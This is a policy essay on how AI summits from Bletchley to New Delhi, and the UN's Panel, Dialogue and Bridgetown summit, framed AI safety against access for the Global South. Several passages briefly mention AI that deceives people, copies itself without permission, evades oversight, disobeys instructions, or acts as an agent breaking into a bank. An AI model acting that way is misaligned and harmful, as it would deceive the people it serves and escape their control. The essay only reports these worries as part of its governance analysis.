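| Main dangers named | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models | Chemical and biological weapons; models that evade oversight | Digital divides; market concentration; threats to reliable information | Demands on energy and natural resources; unspecified "security aspects" |
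| Main promise | Joint research on frontier risks | Cooperation between safety institutes; thresholds for severe risk | A platform for public interest AI | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and skills |

### Bletchley and Seoul

The governments at Bletchley acknowledged ordinary harms in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They named housing, employment, health and justice among the areas where AI already poses significant risks, and called issues such as bias, privacy and accountability "critically important". But their agenda for joint work listed only research on frontier risks and national policies to manage them. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, without promising any money.

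On the first day in Seoul, leaders of only ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). India, Kenya and Brazil, which had all been at Bletchley, were not among them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a longer statement. China signed neither text.

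The ministers wrote more about frontier dangers than anyone else in the summit series. They were concerned about models that could deceive people, copy themselves without permission, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They planned to work out before the Paris summit how dangerous a model must be for its risks to count as severe.

The ministers also came closest to Orembo's idea of deployment risk. They suggested that a risk assessment might cover where people will use a model and what larger system it will be part of. They encouraged everyone involved to "remedy" harm as well as prevent it, as an appeals office does. Yet in the section on innovation, they praised automated procedures for giving people access to public services without mentioning what should happen when a procedure makes a mistake.

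In Seoul, sixteen companies separately agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, and to hold back a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set themselves.

### Who was missing before Paris

Shortly before the Paris summit, the campaign group Encode Justice published a report by young people from countries including Ghana, India, Kenya and Lebanon. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, suggests three reasons why Southern governments might have missed the earlier summits: the hosts didn't invite them, they lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda left out their concerns.

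They don't show which reason applied to which country. In Seoul, ministers from India, Kenya and Nigeria were ready to sign on the second day, so their countries' absence from the leaders' text of the day before seems to have had more to do with the guest list than with capacity or interest. Any of the three reasons could apply to a country that signed nothing at either summit, such as Malawi.

Podar and colleagues propose that after each summit, hosts ask the absent governments what they think of the resolutions and invite their suggestions for the next agenda. This would require few resources, but it would come too late to change the text that the other governments had just signed.

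The report has five requests for Northern governments:

- help Southern countries set up AI safety institutes, starting with a feasibility study within six months
- work towards a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons
- write guidelines and carry out safety audits for AI in development projects
- assess the effects on human rights before a system goes into use
- test AI systems for language and cultural bias, and report within a year

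The request about weapons had little chance at these meetings. A note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) explains that the Paris statement, like those of the earlier summits, covers only civil uses of AI. The summits' idea of safety therefore excludes cases such as an armed drone killing the wrong person in Sudan.

### Paris and the turn to action

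India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, which drew participants from over 100 countries. The version of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The signatories gave priority to narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI sustainable, and stressed helping developing countries build their own capacity. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, India and Chile were among the nine founders of a new platform to support public interest AI.

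The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the companies' promises. They made no new promises about frontier models and didn't mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul.

In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats but called the summit a missed opportunity. The summit was also a chance for France to attract money. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

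The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. Britain did sign other Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

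The American government gave no official reason, the Law Gazette noted. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. The best public guide to their thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where Computer Weekly quotes him warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He was objecting to rules in general, so he would probably have liked a statement with tougher language on safety even less.

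### India's framing

The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South and by far the largest. Singh and colleagues report about 600,000 visitors and 22 heads of state or government. Millennium Post's *AI for All* reports about 118 participating countries.

India organised the meeting around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects such as skills, science and access to AI resources. It wanted governments to talk less about who was building the most capable model and more about how farmers, patients and pupils could benefit from existing ones. Singh and colleagues argue that this approach established development as a proper subject for AI diplomacy, rather than something to discuss after safety. Carnegie India advised one of the working groups, so it isn't a neutral judge.

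Prime Minister Narendra Modi did talk about safety in a speech recorded in Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026). He asked for a framework for training data that respects each country's control over its data. He also wanted AI platforms to be a "glass box" instead of a black box, with safety rules that others can see and verify. He then described a standard illustration of loss of control, in which a machine told only to make paper clips uses up the world's resources making them, and concluded that AI needs clear human values and guidance.

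None of this reached the declaration. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm", "rights" or "governance". On security, governments said it remained important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". They recognised the importance of secure AI systems, voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while promoting the public interest, but they named no particular danger. The working group on the subject was called Safe and Trusted AI and had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing tools. The declaration has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" and a "Trusted AI Commons", which appears to be the AI Safety Commons renamed.

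Negotiators had settled on leaving the word "safety" out of the declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft, dated 10 February, that is nearly identical to the final text and already omits the word. The draft doesn't show who wanted it removed.

### Who signed in New Delhi

The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries in April, since some governments joined after the summit. The signatories include Bolivia, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Tanzania, as well as the United States, China, Britain and Russia, which had never all signed the same declaration in the series before.

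Nigeria and South Africa had signed in Paris but aren't on the embassy's list, and neither are Pakistan and Türkiye. The list gives no reasons, and a missing name doesn't prove a country refused to sign. Still, the first declaration with a Southern host lacked four countries whose leaders or diplomats asked for stronger controls on AI or a greater say in it at the UN later that year.

The declaration's wording helps explain why the United States signed this time. It refers to national sovereignty and omits the words "multilateral", "inclusive" and "diversity". Signing also required no concessions from the Americans. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, used his speech in New Delhi to reject central oversight of AI.

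Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration because it considered the text vague and thought it had too little on global governance and national security. A year later it signed the New Delhi declaration, which has less on both subjects. Its earlier objections make that decision hard to explain. British officials may have decided that a weak declaration was better than none, or they may have been more comfortable signing once the Americans had agreed to.

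### Brazil's warning about computing power

Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, gave the sharpest speech of the leaders' session. He said that computing capacity, infrastructure and capital were concentrated in a few countries and companies. He added that a few conglomerates were taking the data of citizens, firms and public bodies without creating equivalent value and income in the countries it came from. He argued that when so few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, the result is domination rather than innovation. He wanted the UN to take charge of governing AI because no other forum includes everyone.

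The declaration addresses only part of Lula's complaint. Governments recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, but Lula was also complaining about control, and a country can gain access while losing control. If an American cloud company offered every Brazilian university computing time at half price, researchers would have more access. But if they also stopped building their own facilities, the company could control a larger share of Brazil's computing five years later.

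Nolan points out that the declaration sidesteps this concentration. The Paris statement was stronger on this point because its signatories at least named "avoiding market concentration" as a priority.

Kratsios offered a different idea of sovereignty, in which countries build their own systems on American technology. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, argued in New Delhi that governments and hospitals need access to the "turn-on and turn-off button" for the AI they rely on. Four months later, the American export directive of June 2026 illustrated his concern when it led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. India took the American offer seriously enough to join Pax Silica during the summit.

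### The companies' promise to test in more languages

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Indian firms such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

The companies promised to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. If they break the figures down by country, researchers could check Microsoft's estimates of who uses AI against data from other companies. The companies also promised to strengthen their testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

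*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the second promise the first of its kind and a big step forward. The ministers in Seoul had already written that testing methods should reflect cultural and linguistic diversity, but the companies' agreement to do this was new.

As Singh and colleagues describe it, the promise has no minimum number of languages, no pass mark and no deadline. A developer could ask its new model 200 questions in Hausa, find harmful answers to 40 of them, publish nothing and release the model the next day. It could still say it had kept its word, because it had tested in one more language than before. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they required companies to say in advance what would make them hold a model back, while in New Delhi companies promised only to measure.

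Bhatia and colleagues, one of whom directs a research centre at the National Law University Delhi, want independent researchers to be able to run tests without fear of legal threats from companies, and developers to publish their own results regularly. They also warn against simply translating English tests. Tuberculosis is common in India but much rarer in parts of the West, so a translated health test might leave out the questions Indian patients are most likely to ask.

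For Sarvam and the other Indian firms, working well in Indian languages is also a way to win customers from American rivals. That makes them more likely to do the tests, though it gives them little reason to publish bad results.

### Were Southern priorities heard, or did industry win?

A common favourable reading of the summits from Bletchley to New Delhi is that they began with rich countries' fears and finally addressed everyone else's needs. The other common reading, which is less kind, is that governments seeking investment pushed aside both frontier safety and concerns about refused grants and surveillance.

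The number of African signatories rose from three to at least twelve, which supports the favourable reading. Some of the content supports it too, since training, affordable access and locally useful applications are close to what Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo requested at the UN later in the year. But governments promised no money for any of it. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and governments mostly just "take note of" or "recognize" the new projects. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which concerns access to computing power and other basic resources.

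Southern critics who wanted something other than access got much less than those who wanted access. The New Delhi text omits Lula's complaint about data and offers no protection for citizens whose own government uses AI against them. The earlier Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts all mentioned human rights.

Supporters of the unfavourable reading can cite the investment figures. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both companies spend evenly, their first two years will provide only a little over $50 billion of Vaishnaw's total, so his total deserves some caution. Even so, Nolan reports that policymakers who saw Paris as the start of a shift from governance to commerce thought New Delhi often felt more like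 a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, complained that people discussed child safety and loss of control with great urgency in the corridors, but that the official outcome included neither.

The investment may also cause the kinds of harm that critics of extraction describe. In the Carnegie collection, Adarsh Ranjan estimates that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water a year for each megawatt of capacity. At that rate, the one-gigawatt centre planned by Tata Consultancy Services and OpenAI would use as much water as about 1.4 million people using 50 litres a day each. The estimate is rough, because Ranjan's national total for 2025 implies a rate about four times as high. Most Indian data centres are in cities that are already short of water, such as Chennai and Bengaluru, and India doesn't require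 a full environmental impact assessment before a company builds one. The declaration encourages energy efficiency but doesn't mention water.

Still, the two readings are compatible. A country that counts lack of access to AI as the main harm would see industrial policy as the remedy, so India could pursue investment and a Southern priority at the same time. India's wish for many signatories could also explain the missing words. Iran and Israel both signed, as did Russia and Ukraine, and any sentence about surveillance, rights or military danger would have given at least one of these governments a reason to refuse.

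The evidence fits a mixture of these. The New Delhi summit gave Southern governments that wanted more AI much more of a hearing than Southern critics who wanted protection from it. Its declaration dropped the frontier safety agenda, but that agenda's institutes and laws don't depend on summit texts.

### What governments and companies have done since

The early summits produced the most lasting results. The scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley has reached its second full edition, and the safety institutes that grew out of Bletchley and Seoul have tested models together in ten languages. California has since made one of the Seoul promises compulsory, which none of the summits had tried to do, by requiring large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

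Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singh and colleagues write that such bodies now concentrate on risks to national security. The institutes' focus narrowed while the summits' agenda broadened, so speeches began to cover harms like the refused grant even as those harms moved further outside the work of the people who run tests.

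Paris signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI under the UN, and both now exist.

Nine months after the New Delhi summit, its results are harder to judge. One of its main products, the Global AI Impact Commons, is a collection of successful uses of AI that other countries can copy. It describes Adalat AI, a tool that Indian courts use and that African countries with similar legal systems are now trying out. Shruti Mittal and Nidhi Singh, who wrote about the Commons for Carnegie India, suggest adding failures as well. A minister looking up health insurance would then learn about the failure of Kenya's premium formula before buying something similar. They also warn that the collection will go out of date without permanent staff and funding.

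India announced a target of 100,000 of the specialised processors that AI runs on by the end of the year. Modi said in February that the country had 38,000 and would install 24,000 more within six months. That would make 62,000 by August, leaving 38,000 to install in the rest of the year.

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have kept their promise on languages, because not all of them agreed to publish results. Partnership on AI, whose partners include companies and campaign groups, says in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* that it will track what governments and companies promised at all four summits and how far they have kept those promises.

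### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". One of the two priorities is to use AI for prosperity and progress for all. The hosts have brought back the word "safe" in the other, which the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes as "trustworthy, responsible and safe use".

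That wording could cover a pathogen test or a welfare audit, but it doesn't specify either. Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India makes a more specific proposal, that Switzerland start talks on an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. It would audit AI models independently and give developing countries access to testing tools they can't afford. The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of CERN, in charge of preparing the summit, but the government's announced aims don't include an auditing body. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

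## What the United Nations counted as safety, from 2024 to Bridgetown

When Lula asked in New Delhi for the UN to take charge of governing AI, the General Assembly had been working on the subject for almost two years. Its members took up both safety and access, first in separate resolutions and later in separate sessions of the same meetings.

### Two resolutions in 2024

In March 2024 the General Assembly passed its first resolution devoted to AI, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems. The United States proposed it, China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Although it came only four months after Bletchley, most of the text concerns human rights, development and the gap between rich and poor countries rather than weapons or loss of control.

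Governments also called on one another to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law or that put people's rights at undue risk. Welfare software that wrongly refuses grants and leaves people no way to appeal could easily meet that description. But the resolution isn't binding, and it assigned nobody to find such systems.

China led the second resolution, on capacity-building, which the Assembly adopted that July, also without a vote. Over 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. The Assembly asked richer countries to help poorer ones get the skills and infrastructure to use AI. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, wording that Chinese diplomats could quote against American controls on chip exports.

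Each of the two powers co-sponsored the other's text, so the resolutions show less disagreement than their titles suggest. Both resolutions leave out military uses of AI, as the summit declarations did.

### The 118 countries outside seven initiatives

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres, published a count that diplomats still cite. It covered participation in seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe's treaty talks, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Only the seven G7 countries had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

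The count is good evidence of which governments took part in writing the first AI principles. It doesn't show why the others were absent, and it leaves out UN agreements such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all of UNESCO's members adopted. It is also out of date, because many of the 118 have since signed the New Delhi declaration.

The experts recommended new UN bodies to fill the gap. In remarks published by the United Nations, Guterres supported all their recommendations, including an exchange for technical standards, a global data framework and a small AI office. Governments committed themselves to only two of the proposed bodies, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month as part of a wider UN pact.

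Governments took another 11 months to agree on how these would work. In August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the UN Panel to assess evidence and the UN Dialogue for governments and others to discuss it. Neither can make rules. The Panel may not tell governments what to do, and the Dialogue ends with a summary by its two chairs instead of a negotiated text. These limits made the resolution easier for every government to accept, but they also allowed governments to set up both bodies without agreeing on what "safe" meant.

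### Who sits on the Panel

More than 2,600 people answered the UN's call for applications. Tanner and colleagues report that the selection covered 140 countries. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Guterres sent the Assembly a list of 40. Under the resolution, no more than two members could share a nationality or an employer. The United States, China and Germany each have two members.

In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegation argued that the UN was overreaching and that governing AI was not its role. Two years earlier, under a different president, the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on safe AI.

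The table below sorts the members listed by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI into the UN's regional groups and compares each group's seats with its rough share of the world's population.

| UN regional group | Seats | Share of the Panel | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 | 37.5% | about 12% |
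| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | about 58% |
| Africa | 8 | 20% | about 18% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | about 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 7.5% | about 4% |

Africa and Latin America have slightly more seats than their populations would give them, and Asia has far fewer. The usual complaint is instead that experts leave out Africa. Nineteen of the 40 members come from the Global South, or 16 without China and the United Arab Emirates.

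A member's nationality doesn't always show where their knowledge comes from. Rita Orji, the Nigerian member, is a professor in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng, the Senegalese member, teaches at Princeton. They may understand Lagos or Dakar very well, but neither can easily find out how a ministry there uses its software. The Panel is still much more mixed than the team that wrote the International AI Safety Report.

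### How much of the report is about catastrophe

The Panel gave roughly equal space to present and catastrophic harm in the executive summary of its July 2026 report. One paragraph of about 130 words covers harms people already suffer, such as sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots, misleading content and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The next, of about 145 words, covers possible catastrophes, mainly from misuse by novices and from agents that disobey instructions.

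The main text gives the most room to inequality. The chapter on what the evidence shows has eight sections over about 12 pages. About six of those pages concern who builds AI, whose languages and countries it leaves out, and what a country needs before AI is useful to it. Another four cover shared reality and human rights, including children's rights. Two cover AI agents, and capabilities that advance faster than people can measure or govern them. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, since a short passage can contain the most alarming finding, but the Panel is clearly concerned with more than AI escaping human control.

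The refused grant still fits poorly in the Panel's report, which is mainly about general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots. The Panel mentions narrower systems that do a single task, and says they bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions can deploy them deliberately. Orembo says many countries can't count on those conditions. Software that scores welfare applicants or predicts a family's income is usually narrow, so the Panel's choice of subject leaves the harms in Kenya and Telangana at the edge of the report. British officials had made a similar choice of subject before Bletchley.

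A United Nations (2026) press release presented several views of the danger. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, said science can't guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the Indian diplomat who is the UN's envoy for technology, warned about displaced workers, wider inequality and dependence on foreign systems. But the views didn't split strictly along North-South lines, since Maria Ressa, the co-chair from the Philippines, said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high.

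### Is the Panel independent?

A week after the UN released the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors argued in Tech Policy Press that it doesn't establish the Panel's independence, according to Tanner and colleagues' reading list. Dignum had served on the High-level Advisory Body that proposed such a panel, so she didn't oppose the idea itself.

The Panel looks fairly independent of governments. Its members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the report's content. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so no government could remove a name it disliked. But Guterres chose the list, and the Panel depends on donors and a UN secretariat.

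Independence from companies is harder to judge. Joëlle Barral, the French member, worked at Google DeepMind when the Assembly appointed her, and Silvio Savarese, the Italian member, was chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. A panel without industry members would know less about how companies build and test models, and two people can't dictate what 40 agree on. But the members reached only a broad consensus, and readers can't tell who argued for softer wording on topics such as the safety tests that developers design for themselves. The Panel could answer much of this criticism by listing the members who worked on each chapter, with their employers and funding.

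It is also unclear how independent the Panel is from other scientists, since Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report as well. Participants in a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought views on AI risk were converging, partly because the two reports cover similar issues. But two reports led by the same person are weaker evidence of agreement than two by separate teams would be.

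### What 1,500 submissions put first

Before the Dialogue, its organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, campaigners and researchers, who sent over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

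This is the best available evidence that governments and other groups want different things from the UN, but it has limits. Respondents to a UN consultation are self-selected, and responding is much easier for an organisation in Geneva with a policy team than for a farmers' union in Malawi. A ranking also doesn't show how close the result was. Capacity-building would rank first among governments whether it beat safety by 41% to 39% or by 80% to 5%.

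The ranking is also hard to interpret because people may mean different things by "safety". A campaigner in Nairobi and a researcher in London would appear to agree if both ranked it first, even though the campaigner may be thinking of police cameras and the researcher of pathogens. The ranking could also exaggerate how far governments differ from everyone else. An official and a campaigner might both want staff to inspect imported software, but the official might call that capacity-building and the campaigner might call it safety.

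Most UN members are developing countries, so if governments answered in proportion to their numbers, their ranking would mainly reflect the priorities of Southern ministries, not necessarily those of Southern citizens.

### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, with ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members took part, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. All 193 members could attend, but about 30 seem not to have.

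Guterres later said that 111 of the 163 participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, allAfrica reports. This can't be literally true, because it would leave only 52 that had. At least 57 of the participants had already signed the New Delhi declaration, since 87 countries had signed it by February and only 30 countries were absent from Geneva. The Dialogue was still far more inclusive than Bletchley, where 28 countries signed.

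Guterres put safety before benefits. According to the United Nations, he told delegates that AI could "compress decades of development into years", but only after people had tested it thoroughly and settled who was legally responsible for it. The IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists his priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He objected to the lack of consent as well as the danger, saying, "An experiment is being run on our own societies" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Birhane made much the same complaint about Facebook's map of Africa.

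He also asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030. The renewable power target would address part of the complaint about extraction, but it wouldn't help a town that is short of water.

Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Orembo reports that Pakistan's delegate complained that a few countries and companies were writing the safety standards. That complaint is about who writes the standards, so it would apply even if they were all good.

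The timetable made it hard for a small delegation to follow everything. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the session on safe AI at the same time as the one on human rights. The sessions on AI's wider implications and on unequal access also overlapped. A government that sent one official had to choose between the safety and human rights sessions, though an official concerned about police cameras had reason to attend both.

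### What Southern campaigners asked for

Three days before the meeting, two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their own demands in a *Joint statement* (2026). They argue that the AI industry has strengthened neocolonial patterns of development, and that the South supplies the industry with cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water without a say in the result. They hold Chinese companies responsible as well as American ones, and say that a handful of firms from the two countries control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity.

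They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- end extraction by the AI industry
- apply "common but differentiated responsibilities" to international cooperation on AI
- hold companies to account throughout the supply of data and AI
- design rules for data that make the world fairer
- invest in computing power that the public owns or controls

None of the five refers to catastrophic risk or uses the word "safety", although most groups outside government had put safety first. The two coalitions don't speak for all of those groups, and they may also have avoided a word they associate with rich countries and large companies.

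The second demand comes from climate negotiations, where governments agreed that every country must help, but that those which did most to cause the problem and have the most money should do more. This principle could work for AI safety too. If governments agreed to spend $100 million a year on independent tests of frontier models and 193 countries split the bill equally, each would pay about $518,000, a trivial sum for the United States but a serious expense for Tuvalu. If they instead split it by their share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, using the Panel's figures, the United States would pay $75 million, China $15 million, and all other countries combined $10 million.

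China would be the difficult case, as it has been in climate talks. It counts as a developing country in those talks and describes itself as one at the UN, but it builds some of the world's most capable models. A principle that required less of developing countries could excuse one of the two governments whose cooperation matters most. Basing each country's contribution on its computing power would avoid that.

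### The safety theme and the summary

After the meeting, the co-chairs described four areas where they thought views were starting to converge. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies (UN ODET), summarises these areas, and the table lists them beside the four themes that delegates had discussed.

| Theme in Geneva | Nearest area of convergence |
|---|---|
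| AI's opportunities and its social, economic, cultural and technical implications | AI holds promise for development if people weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them needs sustained investment |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: making different approaches compatible | No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and approaches should be inclusive and compatible |
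| Human rights, transparency, accountability and human oversight | Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system |

The third theme has only a partial match, because the co-chairs kept the part about compatible approaches but left out what those approaches are meant to achieve. Three other themes have a clear match. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control aren't among the four areas, although Bengio and Ressa had presented the Panel's findings on some of these dangers on the first morning.

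The co-chairs were looking for points of agreement, so the omission probably reflects disagreement more than lack of interest. Strickland and Viola would have struggled to agree on a sentence about testing frontier models, but nobody opposes protecting children. Still, the resulting UN summary favours the access-first governments, which can quote its call for sustained investment in computing power. South Africa and Türkiye, which asked for stronger controls that September, could find little in it to support them.

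The summary is stronger on capacity than the New Delhi declaration in at least one respect. CADE reports that it distinguishes having access to AI from being able to develop, shape and govern it, as Lula did in February. The summary also restores human rights to the points of agreement, five months after governments left them out in New Delhi.

Some people at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw the meeting as Southern governments' first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance, and credited the Panel with extending the UN's work beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the meeting abstract. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* calls it a welcome beginning, but recommends that the second meeting be more inclusive and pay more attention to rights.

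### The road to Barbados

Gill said 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By November, 32 countries and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier models, and French president Emmanuel Macron had gathered signatures for a separate call on AI security.

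These calls came from Europe, but Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the next meeting in her country, which has under 300,000 people. The Special Summit on AI Safety, in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, was the first of these meetings since Bletchley to have "safety" in its title. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and campaign groups took part, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Negotiators had no common text to agree on, and the programme left out military AI, although Guterres repeated there that he wants a ban on autonomous weapons.

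Gill explained why a small country might care about frontier dangers. Citing the World Bank, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so at least about three quarters of them have no team. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's network in one of those countries, the hospital may have no response team to turn to.

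This is better evidence of vulnerability than the UN Panel offered in July for its claim that the South is more exposed to misuse. It doesn't show how often such attacks happen, but it shows that the damage from a frontier danger, as with the refused grant, can depend on whether local institutions have someone there to limit it.

### Guterres's framework

At the end of the summit, Guterres asked governments to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". As allAfrica lists them, its elements are:

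- safety measures that countries have in common
- similar methods of testing
- safeguards and standards that are easy to understand
- minimum rules on what developers must disclose
- outside evaluators and overseers for the most advanced models
- help for countries that can't do all this alone

The UN chief said governments should finish the framework within a year, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) also reports. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation.

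Only the fifth element is plainly about frontier models. The first four could apply to a pathogen test or to software for welfare claims, depending on what governments decide to test and disclose. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that Guterres wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so they can learn from one another. That could be useful to everyone. For example, Telangana might have checked its software sooner if another government had reported that a similar system was matching people to the wrong cars.

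But a rule about incidents needs a definition, which Guterres left open, and the definition would settle much of the argument over safety. If governments copied California's threshold, no refused grant would ever count. Its figure for property damage, $1 billion, is about a seventh of Barbados's annual economic output. If they counted any wrongful decision, officials would face a very large number of reports, as defenders of the narrow meaning fear.

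He also said that no single model for managing AI risk suits every country, and that countries need to be able to test whether systems work safely in local conditions, which is close to Orembo's reply to his speech in Geneva. He still wanted comparable tests, but gave much more weight than in July to what a country must check for itself.

### Mottley's off switch

Mottley made the most concrete demands of the day. Asked whether a frontier developer should compensate a Barbadian bank that the developer's AI agent had broken into, she said yes. She also agreed that her government needed a "kill switch", a way to block the developer's models in an emergency. The buyer's ability to stop using what it bought "has to be a condition of the sale," she said.

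Liability would give developers a reason to care about countries that buy very little from them. If a company expected to earn $1 million a year in Barbados and its agent stole $20 million from a bank there, compensation would equal 20 years of revenue from the country. Faced with that risk, the company might make the agent safer, or it might stop selling there, which is what the access-first governments fear.

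A Barbadian court could order the company to pay, but the company may have no money or offices in Barbados. The bank would then have to persuade a court in California to enforce the order. It would also have to prove that the developer was responsible, not the person who instructed the agent. Victims in poorer countries would find both steps difficult without an international agreement, so Mottley's demand gives governments a good reason to want one. Milei, by contrast, has offered to limit liability for companies that use AI agents.

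If Barbados used the off switch to cut itself off from a model, its ministries and hospitals would lose the service, but an agent running on servers abroad could go on attacking the bank. The developer would have to shut the agent down, so Barbados would need a right to make the developer act quickly. Neither measure would help against a criminal who had downloaded an open model.

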